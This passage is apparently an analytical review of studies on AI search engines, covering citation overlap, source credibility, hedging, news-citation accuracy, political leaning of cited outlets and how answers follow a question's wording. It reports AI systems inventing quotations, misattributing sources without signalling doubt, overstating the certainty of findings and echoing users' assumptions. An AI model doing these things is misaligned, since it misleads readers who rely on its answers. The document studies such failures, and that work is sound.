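If AI search cites sites that conventional search does not, users need to know whether those sites are any good. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, using 55,936 queries from July and August 2025. The queries were trending keywords from Google and X, questions that Google suggested in response to those keywords, and 2,281 controversial questions from the forum Quora. They ran every query on Google, Bing and six AI systems: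 ChatGPT (GPT-5 Instant), Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode.

Of all the domains that turned up, 37% appeared only in AI search, 38% in both kinds of search, and the remaining quarter only in conventional search. The 37% figure pools six AI systems and compares them with only two conventional engines, so AI search had more chances to produce a domain that conventional search did not. It also gives a domain that appeared once the same weight as Wikipedia. It therefore doesn't show that 37% of the links in one system's answer to one question would be missing from Google's results.

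For each query, Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the domains in Google's results an AI system also cited. The average was 41% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot, 12% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 6% for Grok. Grok's figure is so low largely because 82% of its answers cited no website, as did 38% of Gemini's. AI answers cited an average of 3.4 domains, while conventional results pages contained 7.3, so even an AI system that cited only domains from Google's results would seldom score 100%.

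Domains that appeared in both AI and conventional search were most often the top conventional result. First place accounted for 23% of their positions in Bing's results and 15% in Google's. An even spread over ten places would give 10%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI search is no better than conventional search for credibility or safety, but their evidence on credibility is thin. On Media Bias/Fact Check ratings converted to a scale from −10 to 10, Bing averaged 4.4, Google 2.5 and the AI systems between 2.2 and 3.2. But only 9% to 29% of each system's domains had ratings, and Wikipedia, rated −0.9, accounted for about a third of the rated citations. Much of Bing's lead came from links to its own site, bing.com, which has a high rating. The averages reflect how often a system cites a few large sites more than the credibility of the thousands of unfamiliar ones.

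Zhang and colleagues checked every domain and called it malicious if at least two security companies had flagged it. By this measure, 0.23% of Google's domains and 0.42% of Bing's were malicious, and the rates for all six AI systems fell within this range. AI answers contain fewer links, so users probably see fewer dangerous links per answer, even at the same rate per domain.

It is also unclear whether AI search prefers obscure sites, because the result depends partly on which conventional search engine it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues looked up each domain in a ranking of websites by traffic. The median domain ranked 746th for Google, 2,412th for Bing, 713th for ChatGPT, 1,362nd for Perplexity and 3,912th for Copilot. Most AI systems cited less popular sites than Google did, but ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Mode cited more popular sites than Bing did. Grossman and colleagues, who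 used Google as the baseline, found that the first source came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 53% of queries in conventional search, 40% in AI Overviews and 33% in Gemini.

### What kind of page gets cited

Website owners want to know what makes AI search cite a page. Zhang and colleagues compared the text and code of 10,000 pages from AI search with those of 10,000 pages from conventional search. Pages from AI search were easier to read, with an average US school grade level of 14.6, compared with 18.2 for conventional search, and had slightly more structured code. The differences are statistically reliable because the samples are large, but most of the differences are small and the two groups overlap heavily.

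The researchers then trained a program to predict whether a domain would appear only in AI search or only in conventional search. The most useful clues were a site's popularity, how many links it had to other sites and whether its address ended in ".com". The program found 88% of the AI-only domains, and 67% of the domains it labelled AI-only really were. These results are weaker than they look because AI-only domains outnumbered conventional-only ones by about three to two in the full data. With the same mix, labelling every domain AI-only would be right 60% of the time and would find all the AI-only domains.

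Even a better program would not show a site owner how to get cited, because Zhang and colleagues compared pages that AI search cited with pages that conventional search listed, not with pages that an AI system retrieved but did not cite. Simplifying a page's text might not make AI search more likely to cite it.

### How much each source counts

Huang and colleagues also tried to measure how far each answer agrees with each of its sources, using 1,100 queries per system. They had GPT-4o-mini split each answer into about 15 or 16 single factual statements, and cut every cited page into passages of roughly 100 words. A second language model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, estimated how likely each passage was to support each statement. For each statement, they took the score of the page's best passage, then averaged these scores over all the statements to get the page's score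 for that answer. A page that clearly supports eight of ten statements and has nothing on the other two would score about 0.8.

To see how evenly an answer agrees with its sources, Huang and colleagues take the mean of the page scores, note how far each page lies from it, and average those distances. Suppose an answer cites three pages that score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, and the calculation is:

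(|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.5 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) / 3 = (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2

An unevenness of 0 would mean all three pages backed the answer equally. The averages were 0.164 for GPT search, 0.177 for AI Overviews and 0.178 for Perplexity. GPT search looks slightly more even than AI Overviews, but the difference was small enough to be chance on the 338 queries where both gave answers the researchers could score.

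The same distances show which kinds of page score higher or lower than the others in the same answer. In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points below the mean, and Wikipedia scored 5 points above it. The average page in an overview scored about 0.45, so a typical forum page would score about 0.23 and a typical Wikipedia article about 0.50. Wikipedia scored 3 points above the mean in GPT search and 10 points above it in Perplexity. Government pages scored 3 to 5 points below the mean in all three systems. Pages with a negative tone scored 14 points below the mean in AI Overviews and 10 points below it in Perplexity.

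Huang and colleagues conclude that bias in choosing sources grows during synthesis, because AI Overviews cite forums, which makes the sources look varied, but take little from them. That is possible, but the score measures how much a page agrees with an answer, not whether the model used the page. A Wikipedia article covers many facts about its subject, so it will support much of almost any answer on that subject, including one that the model wrote from other pages. A forum thread cited for one person's experience will support one statement out of 15, even if the model used the thread and reported it accurately. The forum result also comes from few pages. The figure for Reddit alone is the same 22 points, from 149 citations, which suggests that other platforms contributed little or nothing.

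Page length had the strongest effect in the study, and most of that effect seems to come from the scoring. Pages of fewer than 200 words scored 13 to 18 points below the mean, and pages of more than 800 words scored 4 to 5 points above it. Each page gets the score of its best passage, so a longer page has more chances of a good match. If each passage has a 5% chance of matching a statement by accident, a page with two passages has a 10% chance of at least one accidental match, and a page with 20 passages has a 64% chance.

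Huang and colleagues checked this on a smaller sample by averaging over all the passages of a page instead of taking the best one. The disadvantage of short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1, and in GPT search and Perplexity it became a slight advantage. Averaging has the opposite flaw, since it penalises a long page that answers the question in one excellent paragraph. The check therefore does not prove that length has no effect, but it does mean that the original figures are not evidence of a preference for long pages. Those figures may also be too favourable to Wikipedia, whose articles tend to be long, but the researchers do not report a corrected figure for it.

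*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) graded 160,860 citations by how deeply the answer drew on the source, and found only a weak correlation between depth and the length of the cited text. The product mattered more, with 22% of citations in ByteDance's Doubao counted as deep, against 8% in Tencent's Yuanbao.

Changing a source and seeing whether the answer changes is a more direct way to find out how much the source counts. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o extracts from the web and asked it to rank well-known products, such as SUVs, and little-known businesses, such as family law firms in Toronto. Then they swapped two names throughout the extracts and asked again. Entries moved by an average of 2.6 places in the rankings of well-known products and 4.6 places in the rankings of little-known businesses. Chen and colleagues infer that the model relies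 on its training for familiar names and on the extracts for obscure ones.

Another of their tests weakens this inference. When they shuffled the extracts without changing a word, entries moved almost as far, by 2.3 and 4.2 places. The rankings of obscure businesses were unstable, so most of the movement after the swap may have had nothing to do with the names. When the researchers told the model to use only the extracts, shuffling moved entries by less than half a place.

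Their records give clearer evidence that the model drew on its training. On average, 16% of the entries in its rankings of well-known products appeared in none of the extracts. In the SUV rankings, the extracts almost always supported Toyota but gave no support for Cadillac in 58% of cases. Information from training acts as an extra source with no link, and a score based on the cited pages cannot measure its influence.

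### Whether AI search sounds surer than its sources

Huang and colleagues also measured hedging, using a program that counts words from fixed lists. One list contains tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and another contains words of certainty such as "always" and "never".

| Words per 1,000 | GPT-4o-mini without search | GPT search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words | 25 | 15 | 10 |
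| Words of certainty | 10 | 7 | 5 |

Compared with the model without search, hedging was 40% lower in GPT search and 60% lower in AI Overviews. Words of certainty also fell, by about 30% and 50%, although the paper's abstract describes a loss of hedging that preserves the language of confidence. The ratio of certain to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49 because hedging fell more.

With search, GPT-4o-mini's rate of tentative words fell 40%, mostly because its answers were longer. They averaged 87 words without search and 140 with it, which at the rates in the table is about two tentative words per answer in both cases. AI Overviews averaged 83 words and fewer than one tentative word per answer, so they did hedge less. But they come from a different model with its own house style, so search may not be the cause. Perplexity's hedging rate was only about 13% lower than that of GPT-4o-mini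 without search.

Less hedging may also be justified. A model has reason to write "probably" when it recalls the year of a treaty from its training, but not when it has just read the year on a reliable page. The drop in hedging would be a fault if the cited pages were cautious and the answers were not. Huang and colleagues suggest that this happens, but they compared the answers with those of a model without search, not with the cited pages.

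Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, did compare rewritten text with its source, though not in AI search. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, and also rewrote them in the style of The New York Times. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. People often disagree about such judgements. On a sample of 240 pairs, the model came closer to the consensus of human readers than the average reader did.

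Even plain paraphrasing changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of sentences, depending on the model. Paraphrasing in a news style changed it in 44% to 75%. As a rough comparison, the same method found a change in 24% of news sentences that people had written about the same findings. Three of the five models made findings sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain. The other two, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3, did both about equally often. In one example, a radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

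In the task closest to AI search, the models paraphrased, simplified or summarised 500 whole abstracts of academic papers. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues had not yet checked this part of their method against human readers. They also tried to correct the problem on the single sentences by adding instructions, including one to keep the certainty of the original. The models then no longer leaned towards overstatement, but about 40% of the rewritten sentences still overstated or understated the certainty of the source.

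These results make it likely that AI search sometimes turns a cautious finding into a flat statement. They do not show how often, because each model rewrote one text that the researchers supplied, while AI search merges several pages and may choose the more assertive ones.

### Whether a difference between systems is a bias

The overlap between two systems' sources cannot alone prove bias or rule it out. If one system cites Wikipedia for the date of the first mobile phone call and another cites Britannica, and both give the right date, they share no sources but neither is biased. If both answer a question about a weedkiller by citing the same three advertisements, both are biased even though their sources overlap completely.

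Random variation between runs does not explain why different systems return different pages. Grossman and colleagues sent 100 queries to each Google system twice. Conventional Google shared 78% of its pages between the two runs, AI Overviews 66% and Gemini 46%, all far above the 11% to 18% shared between different systems. AI Overviews were also sensitive to trivial edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's". On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list, the similarity of their sources fell from 0.69 for identical queries to 0.49 for edited ones, compared with a fall from 0.86 to 0.74 for conventional Google.

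Overlap can also be low simply because each system cites few links. In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) calculated the overlap expected if ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity each drew the same number of links at random from all the links the four had cited for a query. The expected overlap was 12.7%, but the actual overlap was 0.7%. The method is useful, but the result covers only ten queries from June 2026, all about software for tracking brands in AI search, which Tannenbaum's company sells.

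Conventional search engines also return different results from each other. On the same scale from 0 to 1, Grossman and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.14 between Google's and Bing's results, lower than the similarity between conventional Google and AI Overviews (0.23) or Gemini (0.21). People who used different search engines were therefore already seeing different sources before AI search existed. Grossman and colleagues argue that this mattered less because few people used Bing, whereas AI search now reaches a large audience.

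An answer engine can cite different sources and still give a similar answer. *Ask Again* (2026) compared the lists in AI answers when someone repeated a question. When ChatGPT used the same search query, two lists had an average similarity of 0.82 if it cited the same domains and 0.77 if it cited different ones. Grossman and colleagues found a closer link between sources and wording in AI Overviews. After small edits to a query, larger changes in sources tended to come with larger changes in wording (a correlation of 0.62), though different wording can still tell the reader the same thing.

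Some differences come from publishers rather than AI companies. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 well-known publishers, including Reuters, Nature and The New York Times, that conventional Google and AI Overviews each cited for at least 20 queries but Gemini never cited. All of them block Google-Extended, a crawler setting that lets sites keep their pages out of Gemini's training and answers. Gemini's readers still miss these sources, but retraining the model to favor them would not bring them back. AI Overviews also cited blocking sites less often than conventional Google did, although Google says the setting does not affect AI Overviews. The study does not explain this gap.

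To show that a system is biased, researchers need a standard for what it should have cited. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022), a study of news searches on Google and Bing, tested separately whether each engine's average bias differed from zero and whether the two engines differed from each other. If both engines were biased in the same direction and to the same degree, only the first test could detect it. Zero is the right standard only if the evidence is evenly divided, which it was not in the invented example of the weedkiller and the bees.

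Researchers can also test for bias by comparing similar pages. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) accounted for each page's search ranking when testing whether AI Overviews favoured some kinds of page. But rank is only a rough guide to merit, because the ranking may itself be biased. A stricter test would have experts rate how useful each page is for the question, without knowing which system cited it. The 22-point gap would be evidence of bias if forum pages still scored that far below other pages the experts rated equally useful.

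## News and elections: which outlets are cited, and whether they are reported correctly

News is well suited to tests of bias because several organisations already rate news outlets for political leaning and reliability. People also increasingly use AI search to get news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 10% of respondents got news from AI chatbots, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figure was 7% in the previous year's report. An AI search system can favour some outlets over others, or it can pick a good outlet and then credit it with something it never published.

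### Tracing a quotation to its article

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news passage. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers randomly chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an extract from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They then checked by hand whether each response had the right article, publisher and address.

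More than 60% of the responses were wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. The scoring was strict, since a response that named the right article but gave a bad link counted as partially incorrect. Of the citations in Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 led to error pages, so broken links probably account for much of its score. DeepSeek made a more basic error, crediting the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

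The tools rarely signalled doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but used cautious wording in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of its wrong answers came without any warning. Copilot, by contrast, declined more questions than it answered. The paid products, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more right answers than their free equivalents but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

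The researchers chose only extracts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. This shows that the task was possible, but it also guaranteed Google a perfect score, so the test can't measure how much better Google is at finding articles in general. The researchers also ran each query only once, and they acknowledge that few people use AI search to find the source of an extract.

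Some of the publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, and a blocked tool should have declined to answer. But Perplexity Pro identified almost a third of the 90 extracts from publishers that blocked it. Tools may reach blocked articles through copies on other sites. For example, ChatGPT cited a USA Today article on Yahoo News, although USA Today blocks its crawler. Licensing deals did not guarantee accuracy. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten extracts. Time, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately.

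### What journalists found in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a test closer to ordinary use, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and most broadcasters translated them into their own language. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on several criteria.

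They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and some kind of issue in 81%.

| Type of issue | Answers with a significant issue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | ChatGPT gave detailed figures for China's exports, many of which appeared in neither of the pages it cited. |
| Accuracy | 20% | More than a month after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. |
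| Context | 14% | Gemini relied on Kremlin and Russian embassy pages to explain how long Putin had been president, and left out the constitutional changes that kept him in office. |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | Copilot turned a Czech politician's praise of NATO into a plain statement about the alliance. |

Gemini raises the overall share of answers with significant issues from about 34% to 45%. Journalists found such issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The difference was in sourcing, where 72% of Gemini's answers had significant issues, compared with 15% to 24% of the others'. This made Gemini's answers much harder for readers to check. Rates of significant accuracy issues were similar for all four products, between 18% and 22%.

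The wording of the test may have made Gemini look worse. Each broadcaster began its questions with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible". Gemini often used phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources" while linking to a different outlet or to nothing. Journalists saw this in 54% of Gemini's answers and in at most 4% of any other product's. The EBU suggests that the instruction may have prompted the behaviour. If so, the 72% is too high an estimate for ordinary questions, although the other three products received the same instruction and rarely did this.

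Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% also had significant problems with those quotes. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity listed "key quotes" from a union leader and the city council. The council's words appear to be invented. Perplexity changed the union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks.

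As in the Tow Center test, the products seldom refused to answer. They did so for only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions on local and national stories. Two NASA astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days, but when one broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that this had not happened and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. In Georgia, Perplexity found nothing on the public broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

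The broadcasters have a stake in these results, since they compete with AI companies for audiences and the same report calls for tighter regulation. Deciding which issues are "significant" also takes judgement. But many of the examples are errors that anyone can check, and the broadcasters did not choose questions to make the products fail. They also lifted their technical blocks during the test, which should have made their articles easier to find. Results varied greatly by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

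The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the six months between the two rounds, the share of answers to its own questions that had significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance and more likely reflects easier questions. The broadcasters had to finalize the second set further in advance, so it probably included fewer developing stories, which are hard for AI products. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of three products, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better models.

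### Newer models in 2026

The companies have replaced most of the models in these two tests. The EBU's journalists rated ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, and the Tow Center used Grok 2 and an early Grok 3. By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had moved to GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, and they have released newer models since. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by participating broadcaster DW, mentions plans to continue the research on a rolling basis. But the EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television.

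The closest thing to an update, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), uses a different method. The researchers tested six models over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they collected new articles from six BBC services in different languages and had Gemini 3 Flash write multiple-choice questions about specific details, such as the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur, India. Of the 2,100 questions, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

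These scores are impressive for events only hours old, but the multiple-choice format helped. Without web search, models still got 51% to 61% of the questions right, while guessing among five options would give 20%. They must have worked out many of the answers from background knowledge or from the options. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked for free answers instead, and the best systems' scores fell by 11% to 13%. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had a slight advantage on questions it wrote.

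More than 70% of the errors happened because a model found the wrong source or no relevant one. When it found the right article, it nearly always gave the right answer. Accuracy was lowest for Hindi questions, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. Models answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often reported different details from the Hindi article. All the questions came from the BBC, which is easy to find on the web, so results for a small local paper would probably be worse.

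Suzgun and colleagues tested single facts, which had also been the easier part in the EBU journalists' tests. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement. Such chatbots could still score highly on multiple-choice questions.

AI browsers can summarise the page a user has open, so they don't have to find the article. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that the source article fully supported an average of 82.8% of the sentences in their summaries, and concludes that the summaries are more accurate than earlier manual audits suggested. But this figure is a share of sentences, while the EBU's is a share of answers. As with the audits of AI Overviews, the two figures can differ widely even if the products are of similar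 quality.

### Which outlets AI search cites

If most errors start with the choice of source, it matters which outlets the systems cite. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from 12 OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. The citations come from 24,069 conversations held between March and May 2025 on AI Search Arena, a public website where people type a question, see answers from two models and can choose the better one. Only 9% of the citations (32,865) were to news outlets, and the findings on politics and quality are based on these.

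Yang scored each outlet's political leaning by who shares it, using data from an earlier project that matched more than 1.5 million Twitter users to US voter registration records. An outlet shared mainly by Democrats scores close to −1, and one shared mainly by Republicans scores close to +1. Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning, those above 0.33 as right-leaning and the rest as centre. For quality, Yang used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert ratings, and counted anything above 0.5 as high quality. The leaning scores covered almost all the news citations, and the quality scores covered 81%. Yang's text swaps the centre shares shown for Google and Perplexity in the table below, but with that swap each company's three political shares do not add up to 100%.

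| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Left-leaning | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Right-leaning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High quality, among rated outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 22.8% went to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. Of Perplexity's, 3.2% went to its most cited outlet, the BBC. Yang also calculated the Gini index, which is 0 if every cited outlet receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single outlet receives nearly all of them. OpenAI scored 0.83, Perplexity 0.77 and Google 0.69.

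Citing more outlets can raise the Gini index, which makes it easy to misread. A system that cites two outlets seven times each has an index of 0. If it also cites two more outlets once each, the index rises to 0.375, although its sources are now more varied. Perplexity scores higher than Google here because it cited 1,430 different outlets, many of them only once or twice, while Google cited 881. The share of citations that goes to the top 20 outlets is a better measure of how much a system depends on a few newsrooms.

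All three companies' models cited far more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones, about 20 to 1 for Perplexity and more for the others. The tilt remained after Yang accounted for the user's country and for the topic and purpose of the question. But the scores are based on an outlet's American audience, so they can misclassify foreign media. El País, Le Monde and the Russian business site RBC, which supplied about a quarter of OpenAI's left-leaning citations, count as left-leaning because the Americans who share them are mostly Democrats. The scores may also understate the tilt, because they count The New York Times, CNN and The Guardian as centre, while other ratings often place them on the left. The exact percentages depend on the scoring, but no plausible correction would bring the two sides close to equal.

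Low-quality outlets were rare, and the label is sometimes debatable. Google's most cited news domain, indiatimes.com, home of The Times of India, falls below the quality cut-off and accounts for more than half of Google's low-quality citations. Al Jazeera counts as high quality in Yang's data, but *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news answers based on experts' standards, flags it as state-controlled. Even if low-quality outlets are rare overall, they can be a problem on particular subjects. In September 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were passing on material from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

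Yang then looked at which answers people preferred, using 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user chose a winner. Longer answers tended to win. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets made a statistically significant difference. This is only weak evidence that people take little notice of who is cited, because so few citations went to right-leaning or low-quality outlets that the test could easily have missed a real preference. Most of the questions were also not political, and someone asking about laptops has little reason to care about the politics of the magazines cited.

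### Compared with Google News

Yang's figures show what AI search cited but not what else it could have cited. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) used Google News for comparison. Every day for a week in May 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs. The models returned lists of links, so the audit measures how they select sources but not how they combine them into an answer.

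Google News showed an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic over the week, compared with 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o mini. The gap between Google News and Gemini was small enough to be due to chance. By Media Bias/Fact Check's political ratings, GPT-4o mini and Claude chose outlets further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini chose outlets slightly further to the left.

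This result and Yang's finding that OpenAI's models lean left can both hold, because the two studies use different baselines. A system that cites mostly centre and left-leaning outlets is still to the right of Google News if Google News is further left. All three models gave The New York Times and The Guardian less prominence than Google News did, which may explain part of the rightward shift, since Media Bias/Fact Check places both newspapers left of centre.

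How reliable the cited outlets appeared depended on whose ratings were used. According to Media Bias/Fact Check, the outlets Claude cited were slightly less factual than those in Google News, Gemini's were about the same, and GPT-4o mini's were more factual. When Minici and colleagues used Wikipedia editors' list of reliable and unreliable sources instead, all three models did better than Google News. Claude often linked to the White House, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the reader wants an official statement or an independent report about it.

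GPT-4o mini also ranked outlets that have deals with OpenAI higher, and gave them a larger share of its links, than the other systems did. Minici and colleagues suggest that the deals may affect how prominently outlets appear. OpenAI might instead have signed deals with outlets it already relied on, or the deals might give it access to articles that other companies' crawlers cannot reach. The Guardian does not fully fit the pattern, since it had signed a deal with OpenAI three months earlier.

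### Searches before the 2024 elections

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, counted mentions of parties and issues in search results rather than rating the outlets. Their automated browsers searched from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal in the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024, and from 15 US counties before that November's presidential election. The queries were neutral, such as "european parliament parties" or "who should I vote for". The researchers collected about 4,360 first pages of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, and identified the parties and politicians named in headlines and web addresses.

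In Europe, radical-right parties received more mentions than any other political group on all four search engines, and more than all other groups combined on Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. In the US, Google mentioned the two main parties about equally often. But when queries asked about election issues, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, which is important to almost everyone, the figure was 62%. The other engines were more balanced or leaned slightly towards Democratic issues.

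Damião and colleagues counted mentions without measuring tone, so a headline warning about a far-right party counted the same as one praising it. They argue that visibility can affect votes whatever the tone. Radical-right parties may also simply have been the main news story of the campaign.

The audit found language models more balanced overall, but it provides little evidence about AI search because it includes only 205 answers from language models, and the ChatGPT model it used, GPT-4o, had no access to the web. Copilot searched the web, and it was the only system in the European part that did not mention the radical right most often. Both models named Green parties more often than their support or press coverage would suggest. They also refused some questions, at rates that varied widely between countries.

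### Which baseline to use

Damião and colleagues compared the European results with three baselines to decide whether the radical right received too many mentions.

| Baseline | Google's mentions of the radical right | ChatGPT's mentions of the radical right |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the 2019 European election | 32 points too high | Too high |
| Opinion polls in 2024 | 30 points too high | Too high |
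| Coverage in popular news media | 17 points too high | Not too high |

Google fails on every baseline, though by much less on the last. ChatGPT's answers over-represent the radical right if mentions should follow votes, but not if they should follow news coverage.

The case for using the electorate is that people who ask about an election want to know what their fellow voters can choose from, and that a party with 5% support should not take up a third of the answer. But past results favour established parties over new ones, and polls can be wrong. Votes are also a poor guide on questions of fact. If 30% of voters believe that a tariff will cost them nothing, an answer about its cost should not draw 30% of its sources from people who agree. Yang calls a 20-to-1 ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning outlets a bias, which implies a similar standard, in which the two sides would be roughly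 equal.

Available reporting is a more practical baseline, because a system can cite only articles that exist. Damião and colleagues point out that many widely trusted US outlets count as left-leaning, so a tilt towards them may come from the supply of news rather than the algorithm. But using this baseline means assuming that editors' choices are neutral. Judging by the figures for Google, the European media already gave the radical right about 13 points more attention than its poll numbers would justify. ChatGPT passes this test partly because that imbalance is built into the baseline.

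Conventional search is the easiest baseline to measure. Comparing AI search with it shows what changes for someone who switches, but not whether the change is an improvement. Before the European election, there was a 30-point gap between Google's results and the polls. An AI system that matched Google would have reproduced that gap, and one that corrected it would have looked biased by comparison.

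The remaining option, the most reliable reporting, comes closest to giving each source the weight it merits. But someone has to decide what is reliable, and judgments differ. Claude's sources were worse than Google News's on one list and better on another. Ratings of whole outlets are also crude, and having experts judge each article blind would be slow and expensive.

The right baseline depends on the question. An answer about which parties are standing should cover all of them, and votes or polls are a reasonable guide to how much space each party gets. If the user asks whether tariffs have raised prices, the answer should rely on the best evidence, whichever side's readers share it. Yang's data show that AI search cited very few right-leaning outlets in spring 2025. They don't show how many it should have cited, because they mix many kinds of question and leave out the articles that the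 models could have cited but didn't.

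## Pregnancy advice and conspiracy theories: whether the answer follows the wording of the question

Suppose one pregnant woman searches for "is feta safe in pregnancy" and another for "is feta dangerous in pregnancy". The facts are the same for both, so their answers should agree. The wording could make their answers differ in two ways.

The first is retrieval. Search systems look for pages that match a query's words and meaning, and a page titled "Dangerous foods in pregnancy" matches the second query better than the first. If most of the retrieved pages are warnings, a faithful summary will also be a warning. The system can then present the question's assumption as fact. Query fan-out could reduce this effect if the added searches cover the opposite view, or strengthen it if they repeat the assumption.

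The second is synthesis. Language models tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, so a model might lean towards the user's assumption even when the pages are balanced. Following the wording is sometimes right, as when someone asks for the benefits of vaccination and gets a list of benefits. It becomes a bias when the wording changes the answer to a question of fact, or when the answer is based on a false assumption in the question.

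### An early audit of tone

For *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, Li and Sinnamon (2024) entered 48 popular Canadian searches into ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity every day for a week in June 2023. The searches covered climate change, vaccination, alternative energy and trust in the media, and ranged in tone from "renewable energy is important" to "why alternative energy is bad". A program scored the tone of each query and each of the 1,008 answers from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The scores had a correlation of 0.46, so the tone of the query accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the tone of the answers.

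The correlation was almost as high for ChatGPT (0.44), which cited no sources, as for Bing Chat (0.45) and Perplexity (0.51). This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on retrieval. But the topic can influence both scores. Answers about climate change were gloomier than answers about vaccination, and a question such as "will climate change kill us" would get a gloomy answer from almost anyone. Li and Sinnamon varied the tone of their questions within each topic, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

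They also read the Bing Chat and Perplexity answers and judged that 81% supported the view in the query. The problem is smaller than that figure suggests, because many of the queries contained no false claim. When a query did, as in "climate change is not caused by humans", the systems were more likely to object. In response to "why vaccine mandates are unethical", Bing Chat sometimes called the subject controversial and sometimes stated that mandates are ethical, while Perplexity only called it controversial.

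### Baby care and pregnancy

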